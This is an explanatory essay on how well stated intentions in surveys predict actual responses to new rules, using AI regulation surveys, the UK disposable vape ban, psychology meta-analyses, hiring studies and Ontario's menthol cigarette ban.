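# Stated intentions and actual behaviour in forecasting responses to AI regulation

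## What a survey about a future rule measures

Governments planning a new law can ask people and firms how they will respond to it. The answers, usually given in surveys, are called stated intentions. People do not always do what they said they would, and researchers call the difference the intention-behaviour gap. This gap is a particular problem with rules on artificial intelligence (AI), because most of them are so new that forecasters have little past behaviour to use.

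Some forecasts of how firms will respond to AI regulation come from company surveys. Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* summarises a 2025 report on European businesses by AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm. In that report, 68% of businesses struggled to understand their duties under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Those businesses planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than businesses that did understand their duties. If all firms are treated as the same size, multiplying the two figures implies that European investment in AI would be about 19% lower than if everyone understood the law.

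That forecast rests entirely on what firms said they planned, before they had spent or withheld any money. The 28% is also a gap between two groups of firms at one moment. The firms that find the Act confusing may be less interested in AI, in which case they would have planned smaller budgets under any law. AWS sells AI services and used the same release to press governments to cut compliance costs. Near the top of the page, it presents the plans as actual investment, with affected businesses "investing 28% less in AI".

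### Why officials need the prediction

An impact assessment is the official analysis of expected costs, benefits and responses that accompanies a proposed rule. Many of its estimates depend on how people would react to the rule. For example, a shop loses much less from a ban if its customers buy a close substitute there than if they give up the habit.

For example, when the UK environment department, Defra, first assessed a ban on disposable vapes (e-cigarettes thrown away when they run out), it wrote that it was "unable to predict consumers' behaviour" and left substitution out of its calculations. This was in the consultation draft, *Proposal to ban the sale and supply of disposable vapes* (2024). In the final version, the government assumed that 51% of disposable users would switch to reusable vapes, 29% would go back to smoking or take up some other non-vaping product, and 20% would quit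 altogether.

The officials reached the 29% by splitting users according to smoking history. They assumed that people who had never smoked (20% of users) would quit and that long-term ex-smokers (another 20%) would move to reusables. For current smokers (49%) and recent ex-smokers (10%), they used figures from the charity Action on Smoking and Health, which had found that 52% of current smokers and 28% of ex-smokers got less satisfaction from vapes than from cigarettes. The officials assumed that the same shares would return to smoking. That gives about 26% of all users (52% of 49%) plus about 3% (28% of 10%), for a total of 29%.

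The officials also repeated the calculation with 40% and with 100% of users switching to reusables. Importers' estimated ten-year profit from selling the alternatives was £419 million in the low case, £538 million in the central case and £1,048 million in the high case, so the estimate varied by a factor of two and a half depending on the assumed switching rate. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of options for copyright policy, is also cautious. It gives only an "illustration" of likely costs and benefits and lists the areas where officials still needed evidence.

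### Four ways to respond

A forecaster has to specify which response they are predicting, and four cover most cases. Adoption changes when people or firms start or stop using the regulated thing, or use more or less of it. Compliance means carrying on while meeting the rule's requirements. Evasion means getting round the rule to continue the restricted behaviour. Exit means leaving the market or jurisdiction, or withdrawing a product from it, because of the rule.

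The vape ban could lead to changes in adoption, compliance, evasion and exit. A vaper who quits has changed adoption, one who buys a refillable device has complied, and one who buys disposables under the counter has evaded the ban. A manufacturer that stops selling in Britain has exited. Officials expected some manufacturers to leave the market and others to move to their next most profitable product, but they left out evasion. Their three outcomes for consumers add up to 100%, and none covers people who go on buying disposables illegally.

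In December 2024 the polling company Opinium surveyed vapers for the vape brand Elfbar. Asian Trader's *Vape restrictions could drive two million to illegal vapes or smoking* (2025) reported that 35% of them, and 50% of those who used single-use devices, said they would buy illicit vapes, return to smoking or use more tobacco if the government restricted flavours, display and packaging on top of the ban. These figures combine evasion with two changes in tobacco use. The 35% might be mostly people who would smoke or mostly people who would buy illicit vapes, so the survey result is close to useless for estimating the size of the black market.

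For firms, the unclear boundary is between compliance and exit. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* covered a survey in which a third of European developers at small tech companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements. That counts as compliance, though a customer who has lost the feature might call it exit. Because the developers were reporting something they had already done, their answers are better evidence than a stated plan.

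### "We would consider leaving"

Survey answers about the future come in several kinds, which analysts tend to lump together. An intention concerns the respondent's own decision, such as withdrawing a product. An expectation is a prediction of an outcome that the respondent may not have chosen. In a survey of 113 European start-ups described by the news site ActuIA, 51% expected the AI Act to slow their AI development, and about 12% were "considering" relocating outside the EU or dropping a line of work. The 51% figure is an expectation because those firms were predicting an effect of the Act.

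A preference is what someone would like, other things being equal. The British officials based their 29% figure on preferences. A smoker who also vapes may enjoy cigarettes more but still vape because vapes are cheaper or because of a cough. Asking which they enjoy more will not reveal that.

A stated intention can also be a threat, in which the speaker describes a bad outcome in the hope that the listener will prevent it. Before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) quoted an unnamed industry official who warned that some companies "may be forced to abruptly change or suspend services", and that overly strict rules would give firms stronger incentives to launch overseas. The official named no company and gave no number. Even a sincere threat predicts behaviour only if the speaker can carry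 it out, which can be doubtful. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could use existing export controls to stop the developers of the most advanced AI from moving abroad, and probably would.

A forecaster cannot treat the 12% who were considering relocating or dropping a line of work as the share of firms that intend to do so. Unlike "we will leave", the answer "we would consider leaving" remains true even if the firm discusses the idea briefly and never goes. "Would" ties the answer to a version of the rule that may never pass, "consider" commits the firm only to discussing the move, and the answer gives no date.

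Some respondents cannot form an intention. A hypothetical question asks how people would behave under a rule or choice they do not yet face, and it works badly on people who have not read the rule. A month before the Korean law took effect, the organisation Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups. Only 2% had a response plan and were preparing it, and 48.5% did not know the law's details, according to Asia Business Daily. These figures are useful for measuring readiness, but if the start-ups that did not know the details had been asked what they would do under the law, their answers would have been guesses.

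### The arithmetic

Suppose a share p of respondents state an intention. Of those, a share f act on it, which is the follow-through rate. Of the others, a share g do the same thing without having announced it. The share who actually act is then

pf + (1 − p)g

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 firms facing a new rule, 200 say they will withdraw their product (p = 0.2), so the forecaster predicts 200 withdrawals. Of those 200 firms, 40% actually withdraw (f = 0.4), as do 15% of the firms that said they would stay (g = 0.15).

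| | Withdrew | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would withdraw | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Said they would stay | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The forecast gets the number of departures exactly right, but it is wrong about 240 firms. Most of the firms that said they would leave did not, and the total is right only because 120 firms stayed after saying they would leave and another 120 left unannounced. If the firms that left unannounced include the large suppliers, the cost to customers will be very different from the assessment's estimate.

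A survey that happens to forecast the response to one rule correctly can still be wrong about the next. The formula rearranges to g + p(f − g), and f − g is 0.25 here, so each extra ten percentage points of stated intention adds only two and a half points of behaviour. If half the firms say they will withdraw and f and g stay the same, 27.5% do, against a forecast of 50%. If f and g were equal, stated intentions would not help predict behaviour at all. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give some idea of how large f tends to be, and there are ways to bound or correct a forecast when f and g are unknown.

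The Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on, asks American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. The questions don't concern a new rule, but the answers are a rare series of business predictions about AI that anyone can check. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the predictions with actual use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then faster, and has lately been close to expectations. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the average miss was within two percentage points, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

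A two-point error is less impressive than it sounds because most businesses that use AI today presumably expect to go on using it, so the expected share starts out near the right answer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI and 20% to 23% expected to, a difference of about three points. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, TechInformed reported, and it grew by 14%. Only about 4% of them used AI at that time, so a forecast of nearly twice the actual growth missed the share by roughly half a percentage point. The comparison also can't be used to calculate f or g, because it uses shares of businesses and doesn't show whether the firms that planned to adopt AI were the ones that did.

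### When the respondent is a firm

A vaper who says "I'll quit" is predicting their own behaviour, but a firm's answer comes from whichever employee opened the email. Before the AI questions in the American business survey went live in 2023, testers found that some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know the company's technical plans. The survey lets these respondents answer "do not know", but on a questionnaire without that option they have to guess.

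Even a well-placed respondent speaks for only part of the firm. Withdrawing a product from a country can involve lawyers, product managers, the finance department, the board and perhaps a foreign parent company, and they may not have met yet to discuss it. The head of engineering may honestly report that the firm will leave, but the board may decide to stay after the head of sales explains what the country is worth to the firm.

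Firms can also gain from giving strategic answers, which are meant to influence the rule rather than describe likely behaviour. A single vaper has almost no reason to do this, but a start-up that fills in its trade association's questionnaire can guess that the result will reach legislators. It can answer strategically without lying, by reporting the gloomier of two plausible futures. The incentive probably differs by response. A firm can talk of exit without penalty, and doing so may soften the rule, while admitting that it plans evasion creates evidence against it, so one would expect surveys to overstate exit and understate evasion.

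However, firms may predict their own behaviour rather well when a decision is already in their budgets or project plans. This may partly explain why recent American forecasts have been so close to the outcome. In late 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to use AI, and just over 21% were doing so by the second quarter of 2026.

### A fair before-and-after comparison

To test a forecast fairly, a researcher needs to ask the same population the same question about the same rule over the same period. In most existing comparisons, at least one of these differs.

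When comparing a forecast with later behaviour, the easiest mistake is to overlook a change in the question's wording. In November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". A forecast from the summer of 2025 and a usage figure from that winter therefore answer different questions. An earlier forecast can be compared directly with the outcome. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption was in line with that. The AWS forecast has no comparable follow-up. Its 28% figure was about how much firms would spend on AI, while Amazon's later release, *Majority of European businesses now use AI*, is about how many firms use it.

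The vape polls also differ in whom they asked and in the rule they asked about. In May 2026, almost a year after the ban took effect, Opinium polled 6,000 British adults. One in six of those who had once used single-use vapes had gone back to smoking or started smoking more, according to Convenience Store. That is a third of the 50% from December 2024, but the gap doesn't show that the industry exaggerated threefold, because the 50% included people who would buy illicit vapes and the one in six does not. The earlier question also assumed further limits on flavours, display and packaging. It was put to current users, while the later group may include people who gave up disposables long before the ban.

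The same poll found that 72% of daily vapers who had previously used single-use devices had switched to reusables, compared with 51% in the impact assessment. But the 72% leaves out people who quit vaping or went back to cigarettes alone, because they are no longer daily vapers.

Rules also change between the survey and enactment, sometimes because of the survey. If a government softens a law after firms threaten to leave, and the firms stay, no one can tell whether they meant it. A follow-up after six months can show whether a business has bought some software, but moving a company to another country takes longer. A researcher who checks at six months will wrongly conclude that some firms were bluffing when they are still preparing to move.

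A matched pair of polls gives only the table's totals, with the right-hand column coming from the first poll and the bottom row from the second. To fill in the other cells, the researcher has to go back to the same respondents and find out what each of them did. Even then, g will include firms that would have withdrawn their product even without the rule, and separating them out requires a comparison group of firms that never faced the rule.

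## How closely behaviour follows intention in general

Psychologists have compared stated intentions with later behaviour since at least the 1970s, mostly for health behaviours such as exercise, diet, smoking and cancer screening. They usually ask people how far they agree with a statement like "I intend to exercise at least three times a week", then find out weeks or months later what they did. These behaviours were voluntary, which limits the lessons for regulation, but the research provides a lot of evidence on the follow-through rate (f in the previous section's formula) and on g, the share of people who act without having said they would.

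### What a correlation of 0.53 means

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled ten earlier meta-analyses, which covered 422 studies. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives the result as an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour measured later. Correlations range from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing people's intentions doesn't help a forecaster who predicts behaviour in proportion to them, while at 1 the forecaster can work out the behaviour exactly.

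Squaring r gives the share of the variance in behaviour that intentions account for, which here is about 28%. Because variance is in squared units, this percentage overstates how much knowing intentions improves a forecast. A forecaster who knows everyone's intentions will typically make errors only about 15% smaller than those of a forecaster who guesses the average for everybody.

Recent estimates for exercise are lower. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, which means intention accounted for about 17% of the variance in behaviour.

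Part of the measured agreement between intentions and behaviour may also arise because people report both themselves. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) compares studies of self-reported behaviour with studies that measure behaviour objectively. Intentions, together with people's sense of control over the act, accounted for 31% of the variance in self-reported behaviour but only 20% in objectively measured behaviour. For exercise the figures were 26% and 12%. A regulator who asks firms whether they will comply, then asks them a year later whether they did, will therefore probably overestimate the accuracy of the first survey.

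Correlations between intention and behaviour also don't show whether the overall level of behaviour matches what was intended. If every firm spent exactly half of what it had planned, r would be 1, but a forecast based on the planned amounts would be twice the actual spending.

### What happens when intentions change

A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show how behaviour would change if something, such as a new rule, changed people's intentions. Someone who has run every morning for ten years will say they intend to run, and will run, but the intention may add little to the habit. To isolate the effect of intentions, researchers have to strengthen them in one randomly chosen group and compare its later behaviour with that of a group they left alone.

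In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (2006), Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that tested whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. The treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. The statistic d is the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group and did more of the behaviour than about 64% of them.

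The change in behaviour is close to what the correlation predicts, although researchers often present it as evidence that intentions have little effect. If intentions were responsible for the whole correlation of 0.53, raising them by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35. The increase in the experiments was 0.36. Conner and Norman note that the experimental effects, expressed as correlations of 0.08 to 0.18, are much smaller than the 0.40 to 0.48 in studies without a treatment. That comparison understates the experimental effects, because on the same scale a treatment with d = 0.66 would score only about 0.31 even if behaviour followed intentions perfectly.

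For policy, the useful number is the ratio of a treatment's effect on behaviour to its effect on intentions. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, behaviour changed a little over half as much as intentions did, but the ratio varies. McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, found effects of 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour. They also cite a 2012 meta-analysis of exercise alone in which the effects were 0.45 and 0.15, so behaviour changed a third as much. Some treatments may also have changed behaviour directly, for instance by teaching people how to carry it out. If so, these ratios overstate the effect of intentions.

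McDermott and colleagues also found that telling people about the general consequences of a behaviour was associated with stronger intentions, but they found no technique that reliably improved behaviour. An official who explains a rule's benefits before asking people whether they will comply may therefore get more promises but no more compliance.

Researchers can easily report a change in intentions as if it were a change in behaviour. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) criticised a study of nearly 8,000 people whose title said that certain interventions "motivate action" on climate change, although the study had measured intentions.

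### Most of the error comes from people who don't act

Sheeran also sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did, as the table in the previous section does for firms. According to the US National Cancer Institute, in the median case 93% of people who did not intend to do the healthy thing didn't do it. About half of those who did intend to never acted.

That makes f about 0.5 and g about 0.07. By the previous section's formula, ten extra percentage points of stated intention would raise actual behaviour by only about four points.

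The gap between intention and behaviour is best measured for exercise. In *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap* (2013), Rhodes and de Bruijn pooled ten studies with 3,899 people and counted how many met public health guidelines. A 2023 analysis pooled 25 samples with 29,600 people and found nearly the same pattern.

| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise and did | 42% | 38.7% |
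| Intended to exercise and did not | 36% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to and did | 2% | 4.2% |
| Did not intend to and did not | 21% | 26.0% |

(Each column adds up to slightly more than 100%.)

Researchers usually define the intention-behaviour gap as the share of intenders who fail to act. In the exercise studies, it was 46% in 2013 and 47.6% in 2023. Someone who took the 2013 respondents at their word would have predicted that 78% would exercise enough, but about 44% did. In the invented survey of 1,000 firms, the number that left unannounced happened to equal the number that said they would leave but stayed. In the exercise studies, people who intended to exercise but didn't outnumber those who exercised without intending to by 18 to 1 in the earlier data and by about 8 to 1 in the later data.

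A likely reason is that exercise takes effort, so people who don't plan to do it rarely end up doing it by accident. The errors probably lean the other way for things that people do on impulse or don't like to admit to. Most adolescents say they don't intend to take risks with their health, but many take them when they get the chance. To predict this, the psychologists Gibbons and Gerrard describe a risky situation and ask young people what they would be willing to do in it. Answers to this "willingness" question explain between 2% and more than 10% of the variance in behaviour beyond what intentions explain.

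People could easily evade a rule they intended to follow. A vaper may plan to obey a ban on disposable vapes and still buy one when a shopkeeper offers it. Surveys may therefore understate evasion even if respondents answer honestly.

### What widens or narrows the gap

The figure of about half is an average over very different cases. One of the simplest differences to check is how strongly people hold the intention. *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act* (Conner and Norman, 2024) describes an exercise study that measured intention on a seven-point scale. Among people who scored 5, just above neutral, 28% did the recommended amount of exercise, compared with 33% of those who scored 6 and 51% of those who scored 7. So a poll that adds "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" combines people with quite different follow-through rates.

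The same researchers asked 392 student members of a university sports centre in the north of England whether they would exercise there at least three times a week, then used entrance swipe-card records to count their visits over the next two weeks. The 127 students with the strongest intentions averaged 2.91 visits a week, compared with 1.44 for the whole group. Their average was close to three, but the standard deviation was 2.64, so some of them hardly went and others went almost every day.

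How closely behaviour follows intention seems to depend most on whether the intention is stable over time. Conner and Norman report in their earlier review that, across seven exercise studies, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when people's intentions stayed the same between two surveys and 0.27 when they changed. Intentions therefore explained 36% of the variance in behaviour in the first case and 7% in the second. Intentions about healthy eating that stayed stable for six months also better predicted what people ate over the next six years than less stable intentions did.

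But many intentions aren't stable. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 71% of the variation in daily exercise intentions came from the same people changing their minds from day to day, rather than from differences between people. A firm's plan for responding to a law still in draft may be less stable than most intentions, since each new draft can change the plan.

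Feeling in control of the act also helps, though perhaps less than one would guess. In an analysis of 36 tests, intentions predicted behaviour about 30% more strongly among people who felt in control than among those who didn't. The number of steps an act takes matters too. The National Cancer Institute reports that intentions accounted for about 16% of the variance in cancer screening, below the usual 20% to 30%, and suggests that people overestimate their chances of completing every step. If relocating a company took five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, a board that fully intended to move would still have only a 59% chance of completing all five.

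Competing goals and a lack of resources also keep people from acting on their intentions. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) found that people followed through more on plans to exercise when exercise did not conflict with their other goals. Several studies have found that poorer people act on their intentions less often, perhaps because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. Small firms without a legal department may likewise find it harder to comply with AI regulation when they say they will, but I know of no data on this.

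Some experience of a behaviour makes people's intentions more accurate, because they know what they are committing to. But with a lot of experience, the behaviour becomes automatic and intentions influence it less, as is probably the case with smoking and vaping.

The link between intention and behaviour also weakens over time. In the 47 experiments, changes in intentions had less effect on behaviour when researchers waited longer than the median of 11.5 weeks to measure it. Governments usually need forecasts over much longer periods. Even the two Opinium polls of British vapers were about 17 months apart.

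Asking people what they expect to do, instead of what they intend to do, lets them take obstacles into account, but the evidence that this improves prediction is mixed. Some meta-analyses found that expectations predicted behaviour slightly better when it was difficult or socially undesirable, and others found no difference. Asking about concrete plans looks more promising. *From Intention to Enactment* followed Chinese undergraduates over three surveys, and more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly reported falling short. Those who succeeded were more likely to have planned when, where and how they would exercise. For a firm, the equivalent would be a budget line, a date and a person in charge.

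### Being asked can change the answer

Asking people about a behaviour can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one experiment, 26% of students who had been asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not been asked. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) pooled 116 published tests in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* and found a small average effect of d = 0.24. This is about two-thirds of the effect on behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found for treatments designed to change people's intentions.

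Asking people about a behaviour had a larger effect on whether they did it when the behaviour was easy or socially approved. In some studies the effect reversed, and people who disliked the behaviour did it less after a researcher asked them about it. If the same holds for regulation, a survey could make firms that support a rule more likely to comply and firms that resent it more likely to resist.

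A survey of a few hundred firms will hardly change how a whole industry behaves. But it could spoil a test of the forecast, because researchers follow up the same firms they surveyed, and the survey may have changed how those firms behave. Checking a second group of firms that nobody surveyed beforehand would address this.

### When the answer costs nothing

Economists find a similar gap, which they call hypothetical bias, when they ask people what they would pay for something, such as a cleaner river. People tend to name a higher price than they pay when the money is real. List and Gallet (2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) pooled 28 studies that each used the same method to obtain both values, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real value of only 1.35.

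The two results are less contradictory than they look. Murphy and colleagues found that the ratios were heavily skewed because people overstated enormously in a few studies, which raises the average much more than the median. Dividing every stated value by three would therefore turn a moderate overestimate into a large underestimate where the typical ratio of 1.35 holds.

Companies that use purchase intentions to forecast sales face the same difficulty. Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (2007), in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, found that intentions correlated better with purchases for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than over long ones, and for specific brands or models than for whole categories. Most questions about AI regulation resemble the weaker case in all three comparisons, since they concern a new situation, some years away, and ask about something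 as broad as "complying" or "reducing investment".

### What employers said and what they did

Nearly all of this evidence is about individuals. One of the best-known tests of organisations is a 2005 study by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, described in Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*. Pager and Quillian sent male college students, half of them white and half black, in pairs to apply for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The students carried invented CVs with similar qualifications, and some of the CVs showed a drug conviction.

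Several months later, the researchers telephoned the same 350 employers and asked how likely they would be to hire a drug offender. More than 60% said they were somewhat or very likely to, and it made no difference whether the researchers described the offender as black or white. When the students had applied in person, the employers had called back 17% of the white applicants with a conviction and 5% of the black ones.

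The survey was wrong about the level by a factor of at least three. It was also wrong about the ranking, since it showed no racial difference when the actual difference was large. Part of the difference in level comes from how the comparison was made. An employer who is "somewhat likely" to hire someone has not promised to, and a real applicant competes with other applicants, whereas the phone call presented one person with no rivals. This doesn't explain why the survey showed no racial difference.

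Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects to the design more broadly, arguing that telephone interviews are a poor way to ask sensitive questions and that respondents have trouble remembering a long description read aloud to them. When a survey and a field experiment differ this much in design, a difference in their results doesn't prove that people misreport what they would do.

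*Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) tested whether employers' survey answers matched their real decisions about applicants. The researchers sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to an online survey, where each rated eight very similar applicants and chose whom to interview. The applications varied in a sensitive trait, whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name, and a less sensitive one, whether the applicant had dropped out of college. The researchers expected the survey to match real decisions better on the less sensitive trait, and among respondents who answered carefully and didn't try to look good. It did neither, and the match was poor throughout. Only 480 employers, 16% of the total, completed the survey.

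Pickett criticises this study too. Its survey included applicants with better and worse grades than any in the field experiment, along with different names and photographs, and only 8% of its profiles matched the field experiment on grades, social background and education. These are fair criticisms of the claim that such surveys can't be used to study hiring, but they offer less reassurance to anyone forecasting the effects of a law, because a questionnaire that asks a firm how it would respond to an unfinished regulation is much further from the real decision than a CV on a screen.

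Still, Forster and Neugebauer cite several earlier comparisons in which surveys got the relative effects roughly right even when they got the overall level wrong. If that holds for regulation, a survey could help officials judge which of two versions of a rule would drive away more firms, even if it couldn't predict how many would leave. But surveys can also get the ranking wrong, as in Milwaukee, at least when people know which answer sounds better.

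The firms in the American business survey on AI use forecast their behaviour more accurately than the Milwaukee employers did, but they were often predicting that they would continue what they already did. The Milwaukee employers were judging an imaginary applicant, and a generous answer had no consequences for them. Most questions about future AI rules are more like the one the Milwaukee employers answered.

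### Why a legal duty might change the pattern

None of these studies measured how people respond to a new legal duty. Some of the behaviours, such as wearing a seat belt, are compulsory in many countries, but the researchers treated them as health habits. It isn't obvious whether compulsion would make the gap larger or smaller.

The gap between intention and behaviour may be larger than usual for firms responding to AI regulation. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better when they come from a person's own beliefs about the act than when they come from social pressure. A firm that plans to comply only because the law demands it may drop the plan when it gets busy or sees competitors ignoring the law.

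People often fail to act on good intentions because they forget, put things off or avoid checking their own progress. An inspector checks it for them, and a fine gives them a reason to act after their enthusiasm has faded. This could raise the share of intentions people act on well above the half that is typical for exercise.

Compulsion could also change which people account for most of the forecasting error. In the voluntary studies, people who don't intend to act almost never do, so g is close to zero. A law is meant to make such people act. Someone who tells a pollster they would never get vaccinated hasn't had to choose between the vaccine and their job, and a menthol smoker who says they will find a supply after a ban hasn't yet had to look for one. If many of them give in, forecasters will be wrong mainly about the people who said they would refuse.

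## People asked before a ban or mandate: menthol cigarettes and COVID-19 vaccines

Two cases show how well people predict their own response to a ban or a mandate. In late 2016, a Canadian team asked menthol smokers in Ontario what they would do when the province banned menthol cigarettes, then called them again after the ban. In 2021, American researchers asked workers whether they would leave if their employer required a COVID-19 vaccine. Figures from employers that required one show how many workers left.

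### Ontario's smokers before and after the ban

Menthol's cooling effect makes cigarette smoke feel less harsh. Ontario banned menthol in all tobacco products from 1 January 2017 but left menthol e-cigarettes on sale. Michael Chaiton of the Ontario Tobacco Research Unit led a study of how smokers responded. His team dialled random home phone numbers between September and December 2016 and recruited 325 people aged 16 or over who had smoked in the past month and smoked at least one menthol cigarette in the past year. It reached 206 of them again about a month after the ban began.

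Most of the counts come from *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* (Cadham, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, 2020), a review of 24 studies. The figures for contraband, meaning illegally sold cigarettes, come from *Tobacco use behaviors in response to menthol restriction* (Wright, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025).

| | Planned before the ban | Reported a month after it began |
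|---|---|---|
| Smoke only non-menthol cigarettes | 59.7% (123 people) | 28.2% (51 people) |
| Try to quit | 14.5% (30 people) | 29.1% (60 people) |
| Use other flavoured tobacco or e-cigarettes | 5.8% (12 people) | 29.1% (60 people) |
| Use contraband menthol cigarettes | 11.2% | 14.1% |

The smokers predicted their use of contraband fairly well, but not the other three responses. Their error on non-menthol cigarettes was even larger than it looks, because the 28.2% figure excludes the 25 people who had stopped smoking by then. The 51 people are 28.2% of the remaining 181, but 24.8% of all 206.

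These totals give limits rather than exact values for f (the follow-through rate) and g (the share who act without having said they would). At most 51 of the 123 people who planned to smoke only non-menthols did so, so f is at most 41%. Even if all 30 people who planned to try quitting did try, another 30 of the remaining 176 tried without having planned to, so g is at least 17%, compared with about 7% in the studies of voluntary health behaviour.

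The forecasts may look worse than they were because of how the researchers counted the answers. The planned shares add up to about 93% (another 1.9% planned to add menthol to their own cigarettes), so each smoker seems to have given one plan. But within a month a smoker could try to quit, fail and take up e-cigarettes, which would count as two responses.

Some respondents may also have had no real plan because they first heard of the ban from the interviewer and had only a few seconds to decide what they would do. Chaiton told Reuters that the ban caused little controversy in Canada, so awareness of it was low (Lincoln Daily News, 2018).

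### Trying to quit and quitting

News reports emphasised that twice as many people tried to quit as had planned to. HealthDay (2018) says both that 14.5% of smokers "planned on quitting" and that they would "make a quit attempt". The difference matters because after a month 29% had tried to quit but only 12% were no longer smoking. The 14.5% was slightly too high if those smokers meant that they would stop, but half the true figure if they meant only that they would try. Wright and colleagues list the 29.1% as people who quit, which makes the ban look more than twice as successful as it was at that point.

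The ban also didn't cause all of these attempts to quit. It began on New Year's Day, when many smokers resolve to stop. Of the 60 people who tried to quit, 26 said the ban had influenced them "at least a little": 16 who mainly smoked menthols and 10 who smoked them occasionally.

Non-menthol smokers, whom the ban didn't affect, provide a better test. A year after the ban, Chaiton's team followed up 913 Ontario smokers and found that 24% of daily menthol smokers had quit, compared with 14% of daily non-menthol smokers. If the menthol smokers would otherwise have quit at the same rate as the others, an impact assessment should attribute only ten of the 24 percentage points to the ban.

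### How the verdict changes with time and sample

The accuracy of the Ontario forecast depends on when one checks it. About 12% of the smokers had quit after a month. Wright and colleagues report that 24% of daily menthol smokers and 20% of occasional ones had quit after a year, but only 12% and 10% after two years. They interpret the fall as relapse. It may also partly reflect a change in who took part, since the two-year study had 1,821 participants.

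A separate survey interviewed smokers in seven Canadian provinces in 2016 and again in 2018, after the menthol bans there. Of the 138 menthol smokers, 59.1% had switched to non-menthol cigarettes, 21.5% had quit and 19.5% said they still smoked menthols. Among non-menthol smokers, 14.0% had quit, which was 7.5 percentage points lower than among menthol smokers.

In the national cohort, 59.1% switched to non-menthol cigarettes, almost the same as the 59.7% who planned to in Ontario. The Ontario plans look nearly perfect when checked against the national cohort but badly wrong when checked after one month, and neither conclusion is safe. Nobody asked the national cohort about its plans before the bans. The cohort study also put each person in exactly one of three categories, so someone who smoked non-menthol cigarettes and also vaped counted only as having switched. In Ontario, the same person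 could appear under e-cigarettes.

Still, in later studies, the share of menthol smokers who switched to other cigarettes was closer to the share who had planned to than to the one-month result. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *A quarter of smokers quit following menthol bans, study finds* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis of bans in Canada, some EU countries and parts of the US. Within a year or two, about half of menthol smokers had switched to other cigarettes, nearly a quarter had quit and another quarter still smoked menthols. A month is probably too short for smokers to finish old packs, try substitutes, fail to quit and settle into a new routine.

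Results also varied with the sample. *Effects of a real world menthol ban* (2018) reports on a larger group of 1,003 Ontario smokers, 329 surveyed by telephone and 674 online before the ban. At follow-up in February 2017, 42% had quit or tried to, compared with 29% in the telephone study at about the same time. In the larger group, 33% had smoked a menthol cigarette in the past month, more than double the 14% who reported contraband, though the 33% could include people using up packs they had bought legally.

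By the second survey, when the ban was in force, the smokers were also more likely than before to expect it to make them quit, and less likely to expect to use other tobacco or nicotine products instead. The researchers would therefore have got a different forecast if they had first asked the question two months later.

### How many smokers got round the ban

The share who said they still smoked menthols in 2018, 19.5%, probably overstates evasion. Chung-Hall, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Illicit cigarette purchasing after implementation of menthol cigarette bans in Canada*, checked which brands these smokers named. Of the 36 people who said their regular cigarettes were menthols, 19 named a brand that contained no menthol. The other 17 made up 10.5% of the original menthol smokers after weighting to match the population, and 13 of them had bought a menthol brand the last time they bought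 cigarettes.

The packaging may have caused some of the confusion. Cadham and colleagues describe a study of Ontario packs, which found that manufacturers had replaced the word "menthol" with words such as "smooth" but kept blue as the main colour. A smoker who bought the successor to a familiar menthol brand could easily think it was still a menthol.

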